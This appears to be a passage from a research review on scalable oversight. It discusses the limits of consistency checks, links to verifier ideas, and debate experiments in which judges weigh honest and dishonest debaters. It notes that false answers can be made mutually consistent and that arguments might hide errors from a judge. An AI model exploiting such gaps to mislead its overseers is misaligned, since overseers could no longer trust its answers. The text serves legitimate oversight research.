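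Despite the correlation, consistent answers can be false. A forecaster that gives the losing party a 90% chance and the winner 10% is consistent but badly wrong. A forecaster that answers "50%" to every question is also consistent in one respect, since its probabilities that an event will and won't happen always add up to 100%. Training a model to avoid contradictions could also make its false answers agree with one another.

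The linearity test has the same limit, so a PCP verifier also has to check the encoded solution against the equations in the claim. A consistency check needs a similar link to something known independently, such as past events or questions an expert can settle. A contradiction shows only that at least one answer is wrong, and the checker still has to find out which. A mistake about one clause in a contract may not contradict anything else the model says.

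### Spot-checks of whole debates

None of these experiments gave a judge a random sample of steps from a whole ordinary-language debate or evaluation tree and compared the verdict with a known answer. Guan and colleagues sampled from long evaluations with known results, but the sampled judgments came from a small image classifier.

Experiments on debate usually let the judge read the whole debate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) used 100 grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. It measured how much more a judge believed a debater arguing for the right answer than one arguing for the wrong answer. Debate gave honest debaters a larger advantage than any other format tested, including one where the judge questioned a single adviser. The result supports debate on simple problems, but it doesn't show how much of the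 advantage would remain if the judge saw only a few random passages.

The labelled steps in *Hard2Verify* can't be used to test this either, because its solutions are so short that a judge would save little work by sampling them. A useful test would need arguments with hundreds or thousands of steps and a reliable label for every step. It would also need arguments for false conclusions, written by someone trying to hide the errors. Labelling would take the most effort, since the annotators of *Hard2Verify* needed an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution and about another hour to review it.
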